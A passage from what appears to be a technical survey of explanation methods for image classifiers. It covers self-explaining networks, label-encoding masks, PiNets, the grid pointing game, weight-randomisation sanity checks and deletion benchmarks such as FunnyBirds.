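Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a general form for models that explain themselves with a sum:

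f(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) · h_i(x)

Here the concept value h_i(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the image, and θ_i(x) is that concept's coefficient for the class. One network computes the concept values and a second computes the coefficients, both from the whole image. Suppose the concept "diagonal stroke" has a value of 0.8 and a coefficient of 3 for the digit 7, and "closed loop" has a value of 0.1 and a coefficient of −4. They contribute 2.4 and −0.4, so the score for 7 is 2.0.

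In the paper's image experiments, the first network learns its own concepts. Training encourages concept values from which a decoder can reconstruct the image. Each concept is presented to users through the training images that activate it most. If the concepts are the pixels, the formula becomes θ(x)ᵀx, the same form as W(x)x in a B-cos network.

When the concepts were learned, the second network, which computes the coefficients, was always the larger of the two, so it could do much of the classification itself. In the extreme case, one concept has the value 1 for every image. The second network can then classify the image by itself and output its class scores as that concept's coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

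### A map that spreads the score evenly

With unrestricted coefficients, we can turn any classifier into an exact sum over pixels. Let F(x) be the class score of any network and n the number of pixels, none of which is zero. Set

θ_i(x) = F(x) / (n · x_i)

Each pixel then contributes θ_i(x) · x_i = F(x)/n, and the contributions add up to F(x). For the linear classifier on three pixels, with values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and a score of 1.3, the coefficients are 2.17, 0.48 and 0.87, and every pixel contributes 0.43. If the third pixel darkens to 0.1, the score rises to 2.5 and every contribution rises to 0.83. The sum is exact in both cases, but the map gives the third pixel a positive contribution even though brightening that pixel lowers the score.

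Almost any other map is possible too. We can choose shares s_i(x) that add up to 1 and set θ_i(x) = s_i(x) · F(x)/x_i. A separate network could outline the main object in the photograph and assign the whole score to those pixels. The map would look convincing even if F relied entirely on the background. A pixel with the value zero cannot receive a contribution this way, but the six-channel encoding of B-cos networks would remove that restriction.

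This network does compute the coefficients, multiply them by the pixels and add up the products, so its map shows the weights it applied. That is the usual defence of built-in maps, and it does not help here. The range of possible maps is narrower for a B-cos network, because its W(x) is a product of fixed matrices and cosine factors between 0 and 1.

### The stability penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict the coefficients by requiring them to change slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one around each image. By the product rule, a small change to the image affects the score in two ways:

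∇f = Σ_i θ_i ∇h_i + Σ_i h_i ∇θ_i

The first sum is the effect of the changing concept values with the coefficients held fixed, as in a linear model. The second is the effect of the changing coefficients. The stability penalty is the size of the second sum, which the training software calculates as

‖ ∇f − Σ_i θ_i ∇h_i ‖

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λ times this penalty, where a larger λ favours stability over accuracy. If the concepts are the pixels, the penalty is the distance between the coefficients and the gradient. The linear classifier's gradient is (5, 2, −3), which equals its ordinary weights, so those weights have a penalty of zero. The coefficients that spread the score evenly have a penalty of 5.0.

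The penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% with the largest λ in the paper. Without the penalty, slight changes to a digit produced very different and sometimes contradictory explanations.

Contributions may not predict the effects of deletion even when the penalty is zero. If the concepts are the pixels, a zero penalty makes the coefficients equal the gradient, so the map is input times gradient. For the brightest-pixel classifier, this map does not match the effects of deletion.

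The paper also tests faithfulness directly, by setting coefficients to zero and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The paper describes this as more reliable than blacking out pixels, because zeroing a coefficient removes exactly one term from the class score. But the score drops by that term whatever the coefficients are. The evenly spread map would predict these drops in the score perfectly, so the test cannot detect coefficients that carry the answer.

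### Explanations that change when the prediction does not

The penalty applies to the coefficients but not to the concept values. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can greatly alter the concept values without changing the predicted class. In one example, a handwritten 9 got concept values close to those of a 2, but the coefficients hardly changed and the model still classified the image as a 9.

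Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found their model much more stable than several post-hoc methods. Their measure divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concept values, so a large change in the concept values makes the model appear more stable. Zheng and colleagues also examined a network whose coefficients are the same for every image, which makes it perfectly stable by this measure. The network's explanation consists of the digit's distances to learned examples, and these were also easy to change. One altered 2 was closest to an example of a 0, but the network still classified it as a 2. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) report related weaknesses in newer networks that compare images with learned examples.

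An unstable explanation can still accurately describe each calculation. If the network combines different concept values for two nearly identical images, an exact sum has to show the difference. But a user who has seen the explanation for one image cannot assume that it holds for another that looks the same.

### Masks that signal the class

A mask can also reveal the class by itself. In some models, one network, the selector, chooses which pixels to keep, and a second, the predictor, classifies the image from those pixels alone. If the two train together, the selector can learn to recognise the class and keep a pixel on the left for "cat" and one on the right for "dog". The predictor can then classify the image from the pixel's position, regardless of its brightness.

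*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that masks can carry the answer themselves in practice. It proved that if the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one. On MNIST, a method called L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single selected pixel.

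To expose such codes, the researchers trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels removed. EVAL-X learns to predict the digit from the visible pixels but cannot learn the selector's code. They trained the predictor in their own method, REAL-X, the same way. INVASE and L2X instead train their selector and predictor together.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
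|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is little better than guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57.

Jethani and colleagues note that when a network outputs the coefficients of a separate linear model for each input, those coefficients can also encode the prediction. The evenly spread map is an example.

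The paper describes a second, subtler failure. Suppose doctors want to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal blood test for heart damage makes a heart scan the most informative evidence, while a normal one makes a chest X-ray more informative. A selector can use the blood test to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then keep only the one it chose and leave out the test. In synthetic data where such a deciding feature mattered for every case, L2X and INVASE selected it 24 to 62% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it.

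### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give one definition that covers both failures. A selection provides two kinds of information: the values of the selected features, and the fact that the method selected these features and not others. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with nonzero probability,

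P(label | values, selection) ≠ P(label | values)

In the paper's main example, a, b and c are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a with 90% probability if c = 1, and b with 90% probability if c = 0. The explanation shows only a when c = 1, and only b when c = 0.

If we know only that a = 1, the label has a 70% chance of being 1, because half the time it depends on b instead. If we also know that the method selected a, we can infer that c = 1, and the chance rises to 90%. The explanation is encoding because the selection adds information about the label that comes from the hidden feature c.

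An explanation cannot be encoding if it selects the same features for every input, as the full map of a BagNet does by including every patch. When the weights depend on the image, the problem can arise without a mask. For example, the function c·a + (1 − c)·b is an exact sum if we treat c and 1 − c as weights. This sum assigns the score to a or b and nothing to c, just as attention assigns nothing to the comparisons that set its weights.

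Some common tests favour encoding explanations. Two of them, ROAR and FRESH, measure how well the label can be predicted after the selected features are removed. In the example, the remaining features carry no information about the label, so both tests give the encoding explanation the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding. But if explanations in the example may show only one feature, none can reach that score, and EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation higher than one that always shows c. This is because predicting from whichever of a or b is selected gives the right label 90% of the time, while predicting from c alone is no better than guessing.

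Explanations can also do well on EVAL-X without describing the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an accuracy of 83.7% for selections of ten words from each film review. The researchers chose words associated with the predicted label, without examining how the model reached that label. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

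### Testing whether masks reveal the class

Sum-of-Parts keeps the backbone fixed during training, so the mask generator and the backbone cannot learn a code together. The generator might still learn to encode the class in its masks.

You et al. tested whether masks reveal the class by training a convolutional network to predict it from the masks alone. On ImageNet-S, the network's accuracy was 0.10% for Sum-of-Parts masks, the level of random guessing. It was 13.40% for masks that kept the top 20% of a full-gradient map and 10.66% for those from AGI, another post-hoc method. They conclude that Sum-of-Parts masks do not leak information about the label.

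The result is evidence against a simple code, such as masks that select a different corner of the image for each class. This network, with this training, could not find the class in the masks, but another network might. An accuracy of exactly chance is also a little surprising, because the Sum-of-Parts groups overlapped object outlines better than the full-gradient maps did, and an object's outline normally gives some hint of what it is. The probing network may therefore have failed to learn anything from these masks, even if they contained some information.

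A mask can also help encode the class without revealing it on its own. In the example with a, b and c, knowing only which feature the method selected leaves the label's probability at 50%, so a probe of the masks would miss the encoding. The selection is informative only when combined with the selected value. Detecting this requires comparing predictions from the visible pixels with and without the knowledge that the generator chose them. The probe also ignores the group weights, which could carry the answer too.

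Conversely, a positive result does not prove that a mask is misleading. A mask that follows a giraffe's outline reveals the class because giraffes have a distinctive shape. If the visible pixels show the same shape, the selection adds no information to them, so it is not encoding as Puli and colleagues define it.

### Pointwise-interpretable Networks

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, return to sums with input-dependent coefficients. In their Pointwise-interpretable Networks, or PiNets, an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder turns these into one coefficient π_p(x) for each pixel. The last step is

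score = a + Σ_p π_p(x) · z_p

Here z_p is usually the value of pixel p, though the designer can choose other features that people understand. The constant a does not belong to any pixel. The paper calls the multiplication by z_p a second look at the data.

Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that an explanation should come immediately before the prediction and produce it in one simple step. They call this explanatory alignment, which is unrelated to the cosine in B-cos networks. B-cos networks fall short of their standard because the sum over pixels appears only after one multiplies all the layers together. They also criticise self-explaining networks with learned concepts, because the meaning of these concepts is often unclear.

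The evenly spread map meets this standard, since its coefficients are computed first and one sum over pixels then gives the score. The paper acknowledges that alignment is not enough. It says an explanation should also capture the relevant part of the image, contain enough information to recover the prediction, and not depend heavily on the surroundings.

The main experiment tested whether networks could detect a triangle in synthetic grey images with up to four shapes. The researchers trained 30 networks of each type. PiNets with an unsuitable decoder classified the images accurately, but their maps looked random. Lobet and Chiaromonte connect this with the findings of Jethani and colleagues and explain that this decoder merely passes the encoder's prediction to the sum. A decoder that mirrored the encoder's layers produced maps that highlighted the triangles, although training used only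 the class labels.

The researchers compared these maps with those from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method based on gradients, applied to ordinary networks. The unprocessed PiNet maps located triangles better. When the researchers turned the maps into outlines using each method's best threshold, ordinary PiNets did somewhat worse than Grad-CAM. Averaging ten PiNets made the two methods about equal. So did training a PiNet with a penalty for changes in its map when the image is multiplied by its coefficients. Training with 25 correct outlines made the maps almost perfect.

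To check whether the maps contained enough information, the researchers multiplied each image by its coefficients and classified the result. Accuracy fell sharply for PiNets with the unsuitable decoder and fell least for the averaged networks. They left a thorough test of dependence on the surroundings to later work.

In a second experiment, a PiNet learned to estimate how much of a satellite image was under water. It was trained only on total flooded areas, while a comparison network was trained on maps that labelled every pixel. The PiNet's maps had an overlap score of 0.256 on flooded areas, compared with 0.332 for the other network, and the two were about equal on dry land (0.819 and 0.814). This version of PiNet did not multiply the coefficients by the pixel values, so its estimated area was the sum of the map's values.

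Lobet and Chiaromonte take this as evidence that a well-designed PiNet needs meaningful maps to predict accurately. But a correct total does not require a correct map. If 30% of an image is under water, a coefficient of 0.3 at every pixel gives exactly the right area. The PiNet did not learn this solution, probably because its pre-trained encoder and its decoder made it easier to recognise water pixel by pixel.

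## Testing explanations by location and by randomised weights

The simplest test of a contribution map is to add up the contributions and compare the total with the class score. A built-in map passes automatically, because the network computes its score as that same sum. The check can therefore only reveal mistakes in the code, such as a forgotten bias.

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, uses it for this purpose. The model is a small transformer for medical images whose class score is a weighted average of patch scores from two layers. The audit found no error beyond rounding. But users see a different map, because a softmax first turns the patch scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 5, 1, −2 and 0 become 0.975, 0.018, 0.001 and 0.007. Adding 2 to every patch score would raise their average from 1 to 3 but leave the shares unchanged. According to the paper,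 only the raw patch scores add up to the class score.

The check can also miss mistakes. If a programmer forgets to hold the cosine factors constant when computing a B-cos map, the two-pixel B-cos unit gets contributions of 2.952 and −1.152 instead of 1.8 and 0, but both pairs add up to 1.8.

### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game tests where the contributions fall. Researchers tile images of different classes into one large image and compute a contribution map for each class. The location score for a class is

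(positive contributions in the class's own tile) / (positive contributions in all tiles)

If all the positive contributions are in the correct tile, the score is 100%. A map that spreads them evenly over a 3 × 3 grid scores 11.1%.

Suppose the contributions to "cat" in such a grid have these totals:

| Tile | Positive | Negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | −3 | 9 |
| Fox | 2 | −5 | −3 |
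| Other seven tiles | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole grid | 15 | −8 | 7 |

The class score is 7 and the location score is 12/15, or 80%. The location score ignores negative contributions, but they can still affect it if the researchers first smooth the map by averaging neighbouring pixels. If positive and negative contributions are finely mixed within each tile, smoothing cancels them out. The cat tile then has 9 left and the fox tile has no positive contributions, so the location score rises to 9/10, or 90%, although the network and its class score are unchanged.

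To test their 2022 B-cos networks, Böhle and colleagues built 500 grids of 3 × 3 images. They drew the classes for each grid at random and, for each class, took the most confidently and correctly classified image they had not yet used. They compared the networks' built-in maps with those from seven post-hoc methods, applying these methods both to the B-cos networks and to the conventional versions of the same designs. They smoothed the maps over 15 × 15 pixels, except those from LIME and RISE, two post-hoc methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

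The built-in maps scored close to the maximum and beat every post-hoc method on all four B-cos networks. No post-hoc method scored higher on a conventional network than the built-in map did on the B-cos version of that network. Grad-CAM and LIME often scored well, but their results varied widely. Böhle and colleagues add that Grad-CAM's task is easier because it explains only the end of the network, for example 1 of the 121 layers in a DenseNet-121.

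The location score also depends on design details that hardly affect accuracy. In a converted ResNet-18, Arya and colleagues changed the order in which the network averages over positions and applies its classifier. Accuracy stayed at 71.5%, but the location score fell from 86.8% to 63.8%. The order makes no difference in a BagNet. It presumably matters in a B-cos network because the classifier also multiplies its output by a cosine.

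### When a contribution in the wrong tile is correct

The location score counts every positive contribution outside a class's own tile as an error. But the network processes the whole grid, so something in another tile may raise the class score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives an example with two breeds of dog in opposite corners of a grid. The network classifies each photograph correctly by itself, but in the grid, features of one dog also affect the score for the other's breed. A map that shows this is correct but gets a lower location score. If the fox's ears really add 2 to the "cat" score in the example above, a map with a location score of 100% would be wrong.

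Using confidently classified images makes such shared evidence less likely but does not rule it out. The location score therefore depends on the network as well as the map. A B-cos network might score higher than a conventional one because it relies on features more specific to each class, even if both maps describe their networks equally well. Comparing several methods on the same network avoids this problem, but the method with the highest score is not necessarily the most faithful.

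### Disconnecting the tiles

Rao and colleagues solved part of the problem by changing the network so that some contributions are known to be impossible. In their DiFull setting, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. No pixel in another tile can affect that classifier's score, so any contribution assigned to such a pixel is an error. In the DiPart setting, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each classifier averages only the positions centred on its own tile. Pixels just across the border can still have some influence because receptive fields overlap.

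The researchers tested post-hoc methods on a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18, using 2 × 2 grids of images that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. In DiFull and DiPart, two opposite corners contained images of the same class. A method that highlights everything typical of the class would mark both, although only one can affect the score.

Input times gradient and integrated gradients did poorly on the ordinary grid, where their positive contributions were almost as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. On DiFull they were nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid, but on DiFull it often marked both images of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over the whole grid. RISE did poorly in both settings. It hides random parts of the grid, so it can attribute to a pixel in the wrong tile the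 effect of other pixels hidden or shown with it.

Methods differed partly because researchers usually apply them at different layers. When Rao and colleagues applied input times gradient and integrated gradients to the last convolutional layer, as is usual for Grad-CAM, the three methods performed about equally well on the ordinary grid. Smoothing also had a large effect. On the VGG-11, integrated gradients computed for the pixels beat Grad-CAM once the researchers smoothed the map over a width of 257 pixels, which is wider than a tile.

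Smoothing improved input times gradient on the VGG-11 but not on the ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues explain that batch normalisation centres values around zero, so the signs of the contributions become almost random and the biases contain the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class. B-cos networks have no such biases, which may be one reason for their high location scores.

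A B-cos map would pass DiFull automatically, because the weight on a disconnected pixel is zero. Noisy gradient maps pass for the same reason, so the test can identify maps that are certainly wrong but cannot show that a B-cos map is better than a gradient map.

None of these tests can show whether the contributions inside the right tile are faithful, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. If both pixels of the two-pixel unit lie in the cat's tile, the unit's built-in contributions, input times gradient and Shapley values all get a location score of 100%, although they disagree about both pixels. A map that assigned the whole "cat" score to a fence behind the cat would also get 100%.

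### Replacing the weights with random ones

A map can also highlight an object without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training, produces pictures that look much like some popular explanations. They test for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain anything the network learned in training.

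The researchers randomised the layers cumulatively, starting with the last, and also one at a time. A second test compares the map with one from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map for a completely randomised network as for the trained one.

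The result for input times gradient depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the contributions stayed high. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the last layers.

The linear classifier on three pixels shows how this can happen. The pixel values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the trained weights of 5, 2 and −3 give contributions of 1.0, 1.8 and −1.5. Random weights of −4, −3 and 2 change the contributions to −0.8, −2.7 and 1.0. Ignoring signs, the second pixel is still the largest, followed by the third and then the first, so the rank correlation is 1. With signs, the order is exactly reversed and the correlation is −1. The brightest pixel has the largest contribution in magnitude with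 both sets of weights mainly because its value is large, which is why the input remains visible in such maps.

The new contributions add up to −2.5, which is the randomised classifier's score. A built-in map is therefore just as exact for an untrained network as for a trained one. The formula for the map contains the weights, so we already know that the map depends on them, and passing the test adds little. Sarpong and Commey point out more generally that an explanation method can pass both randomisation tests and still be uninformative.

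The test is more useful if one part of a model computes the score and another determines the map. In the model described earlier, a separate network outlines the main object and assigns the whole score to those pixels. If we randomise only the classifier, every contribution changes by the same factor and the outline stays the same. This shows that the classifier does not influence which pixels the map highlights. If we also randomised the outlining network, the map would change and the model would pass the test.

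### Results for models that add up patches

Nobody seems to have published a result of the randomisation test for a B-cos network or a BagNet. Böhle and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues to warn that better-looking explanations are often less faithful, but tested their own maps with the grid pointing game. However, researchers have applied the randomisation test to two transformers whose class scores are sums over patches.

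*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) adapts the vision transformer into the Hindered Transformer, or HiT. At each layer of HiT, a separate summary token collects a weighted sum of the patches' values, but the patches do not exchange information with each other through attention. A linear classifier turns the final sum into class scores. Each score is therefore a sum of patch contributions, with the biases divided equally among the patches. A patch's contribution still depends on the other patches, because the attention weights depend on all of them.

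When the researchers randomised HiT's weights from the last layer down, the correlation between the new and original maps fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They conclude that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that the map depends on the trained weights. It doesn't establish whether each contribution has the right size.

For Angelakis's model, the result of the randomisation test depends on how similarity is measured. After randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the old and new maps was negative, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to chance. The cosine similarity, however, was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. It stayed high probably because the softmax had turned both maps into lists of small positive numbers. If these numbers are all of similar size,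 any two such lists have a cosine close to 1, whatever the order of the patches.

In the same paper, Angelakis compressed the model so that much of its arithmetic uses 8-bit integers, and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.999955 and a rank correlation of 0.9944 between the maps before and after. The rank correlation is better evidence that compression preserved the explanations, because even random weights give a cosine similarity of 0.963.

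### Criticism of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test should not be used to rank explanation methods. Their first objection concerns SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, which Adebayo and colleagues also used. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small region, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produces fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. Such a method gets one of the best possible results, although its maps contain no information.

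The second objection is that a faithful map should often stay partly the same when only part of the network is randomised. Randomising from the last layer down leaves the early layers intact at first. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, later layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. In a BagNet, for example, a patch whose features are all zero contributes nothing under any weights in the final classifier. Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of a VGG-16 and found that areas such as grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant. In a ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry information past individual layers, the class scores after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

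Other choices also affect the result. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passes once the comparison takes signs into account. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks designed so that each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how researchers draw the random weights.

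Researchers still use the test, but some have changed how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all the layers in turn. It reports rank correlations and a comparison of edge directions, but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

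## Testing explanations by deleting parts of the image

A contribution map can highlight the right object and depend on the trained weights but still give every part of the image the wrong share of the score. In a deletion test, researchers check these shares by replacing part of the image with a baseline, measuring how much the score changes, and comparing that change with the part's contribution.

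### Single and incremental deletion

In single deletion, researchers delete one part at a time and restore it before deleting the next. They usually compare contributions and deletion effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the parts in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Contributions that sum exactly to the score do not guarantee a high correlation. In the four-pixel B-cos example above, the contributions are 1.08, 0, 0 and 0. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 1.08, and setting the fourth to zero has no effect. Setting the second or third to zero raises the score by 1.26 or 0.72, because these pixels reduce the score through the cosines even though their contributions are zero. With rises counted as negative drops, the rank correlation between the contributions and the drops in score is 0.77.

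In incremental deletion, researchers remove more and more of the image, starting with the pixels that contribute most, and record the probability of the class after each step. A fast drop suggests that the contributions are faithful. Some researchers start with the pixels that contribute least instead, in which case a slow drop suggests faithfulness.

Incremental deletion is a poor way to compare different networks, because the result also depends on how confident they are. Suppose a network's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by 4, and deleting the two most important patches reduces the gap to 2 and then to 0. The probability of "cat" goes from 0.98 to 0.88 to 0.50, an average of 0.79. A second network whose scores are all half as large makes the same predictions and ranks the patches in the same order, but its probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, an average of 0.70. The lower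 average makes its map appear better, but only because the network is less confident. Single deletion avoids this, since halving all the scores does not change the order of the deletion effects.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele tried to limit the problem for their B-cos transformers by testing only the 250 images that each network classified correctly with the most confidence. Hesse and colleagues object in their 2024 benchmark that such images may not be typical.

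### Unfamiliar images and revealing masks

Both kinds of deletion usually produce images unlike any in the training data, so a drop in the score may only reflect the effect of blank squares on the network. Some researchers fill the gap with content from a generative model so the image looks more natural. Others use ROAR, which retrains the network on images with the deleted pixels missing. The test images then resemble the training images, but each explanation method needs its own retrained networks, so the methods are no longer compared on the same network.

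Retraining also makes another fault worse. A mask that follows an object's outline can reveal the class, as in the giraffe example above, and a network retrained on such images can learn to recognise the shape of the hole. The deletion has then added information about the class while removing some. One can measure this information as

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask M, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the class C is known. If researchers choose the mask at random, without looking at the image, knowing the class does not help to predict the mask. The two terms are then equal, so the mask carries no information about the class. Researchers can therefore train the network on images with random deletions without teaching it to infer the class from the mask.

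### Birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues avoided blank squares in *FunnyBirds* by generating the images themselves. A graphics program renders cartoon birds by adding a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings to the same neutral body. Each part comes in several versions, giving 2,592 possible combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The researchers delete a beak by rendering the scene again without it.

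The networks were also trained on incomplete birds. In half of the 50,000 training images, the researchers removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. An incomplete bird can fit several species, so any species that has all the remaining parts counted as correct during training.

A part's contribution is the sum of the contributions of its pixels. The single-deletion score rescales the average rank correlation ρ̄ over the 500 test images to lie between 0 and 1:

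score = (1 + ρ̄) / 2, so ρ̄ = 2 × score − 1

A score of 0.5 therefore means the contributions give no information about the order of the deletion effects. The table gives both numbers for the three models with built-in maps and for some post-hoc methods. Background independence is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

| Network | Map | Accuracy | Background independence | Single-deletion score | Mean rank correlation |
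|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Built-in | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| X-DNN | Built-in | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention rollout | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

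None of these correlations is high. With five parts, a ranking that is perfect except for two swapped neighbours still has a correlation of 0.9. The built-in maps scored higher than integrated gradients, the best post-hoc method on the ordinary ResNet-50, but the X-DNN's lead was only 0.01. That lead may be due to chance, because scores of this kind changed by up to 0.03 when the researchers trained several networks a second time. Post-hoc methods on other networks matched or beat the built-in maps.

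Attention rollout gives the same map for every class. It still equalled BagNet on single deletion, which was possible because that test considers only the correct class. *FunnyBirds* also tests whether a map distinguishes classes. For each image, it picks two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird, and checks whether each species' map favours the pair that species shares. BagNet passed in 99% of cases, the B-cos network in 89%, the X-DNN in 87%, and RISE on the transformer in 75%.

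BagNet's correlation is far from 1 even though each patch contributes separately. One likely reason is that bird parts do not line up with patches. A 33-pixel patch may contain both the beak and an eye, so removing the beak changes the whole patch's contribution. Removing a part also uncovers whatever is behind it, which adds its own contribution.

The B-cos network relied on the background more than any other network in the comparison. Removing a background object noticeably changed its class score in 13% of cases, compared with at most 2% for the others. Hesse and colleagues found this surprising and did not establish the cause. A map that assigns contributions to the background may be correct for such a network, so the network's score for explanation quality cannot show whether its classification relies on the bird.

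Deletion scores can depend heavily on the evaluation code. *FunnyBirds* gave ProtoPNet, a network that compares image patches with learned examples, a single-deletion score of 0.24, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.52. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) reported a programming error, and fixing it raised the same network's score to 0.75. The original evaluation had also drawn each of ProtoPNet's explanations as a filled box. Using the network's finer similarity maps instead raised the score to 0.83, above BagNet's. Opłatek and colleagues also trained versions of ProtoPNet on three standard designs, and their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.73, so the network's design affects the score too.

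### Sixteen patches of a photograph

Ordinary photographs do not have removable parts. For ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues therefore returned to blank squares but trained the networks to expect them. Their in-domain single-deletion score takes four steps:

1. Divide each image into 16 square patches.
2. Fine-tune the network for 30 passes through the training data, with one random patch blanked in half of the images.
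3. For each test image, blank each patch in turn and record how far the score of the correct class drops.
4. Add up the contributions inside each patch, and calculate the rank correlation between these 16 sums and the 16 drops. The final score is the average over all test images.

The patch is chosen at random, so the mask contains no information about the class. The classifier also trains on equal numbers of intact and blanked images, as in the test, where each measurement compares one of each.

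| Network | Map | In-domain score | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Accuracy after, worst patch blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Built-in | 0.797 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 55.21% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.314 | 75.88% | 75.81% | 38.26% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, random-value baseline | 0.255 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 53.97% |

Integrated gradients with a random-value baseline scored highest of the post-hoc methods on the ordinary ResNet-50. The B-cos map scored somewhat higher, and BagNet scored much higher than both, but BagNet was more than seven percentage points less accurate than the B-cos network. The more accurate networks in the benchmark tended to have less predictive maps, and adding layers to a ResNet lowered the score of most methods.

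Removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-50 improved every method tested, and removing the remaining biases improved almost all of them further. This is some evidence for the X-DNN design, although a bias-free network's contributions still depend on the whole image.

The ranking of methods hardly changed when the baseline was random values or a blurred copy of the image, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking. Using 4 or 64 patches also gave similar rankings, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to separate them well. The test does not check how a map distributes contributions within a patch.

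Fine-tuning on blanked images did change which post-hoc method came first. The table compares three deletion tests of methods on a ResNet-50, where higher scores are better:

| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion without fine-tuning | In-domain single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated gradients, random-value baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
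| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Input times gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM did best in both tests that used images unfamiliar to the network, but lost its lead once the network had been trained on images with blank patches. The tests also gave conflicting results on whether keeping the signs of contributions helps. Replacing contributions with their absolute values raised the incremental-deletion score of integrated gradients with a zero baseline from 0.162 to 0.264, but lowered its in-domain score from 0.196 to 0.111. In incremental deletion, researchers normally compute the map once and keep using it even when little of the image is left. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step, the signed versions of input times gradient and integrated gradients did best. A map's signs therefore seem most informative about images close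 to the one it was computed for.

### Why two exact sums score so differently

BagNet-33 and the B-cos ResNet-50 both have exact sums, so exactness cannot explain the gap between 0.797 and 0.314. The most likely explanation is that only BagNet's contributions are separate. This is an interpretation, because the benchmark did not isolate the effect of separation.

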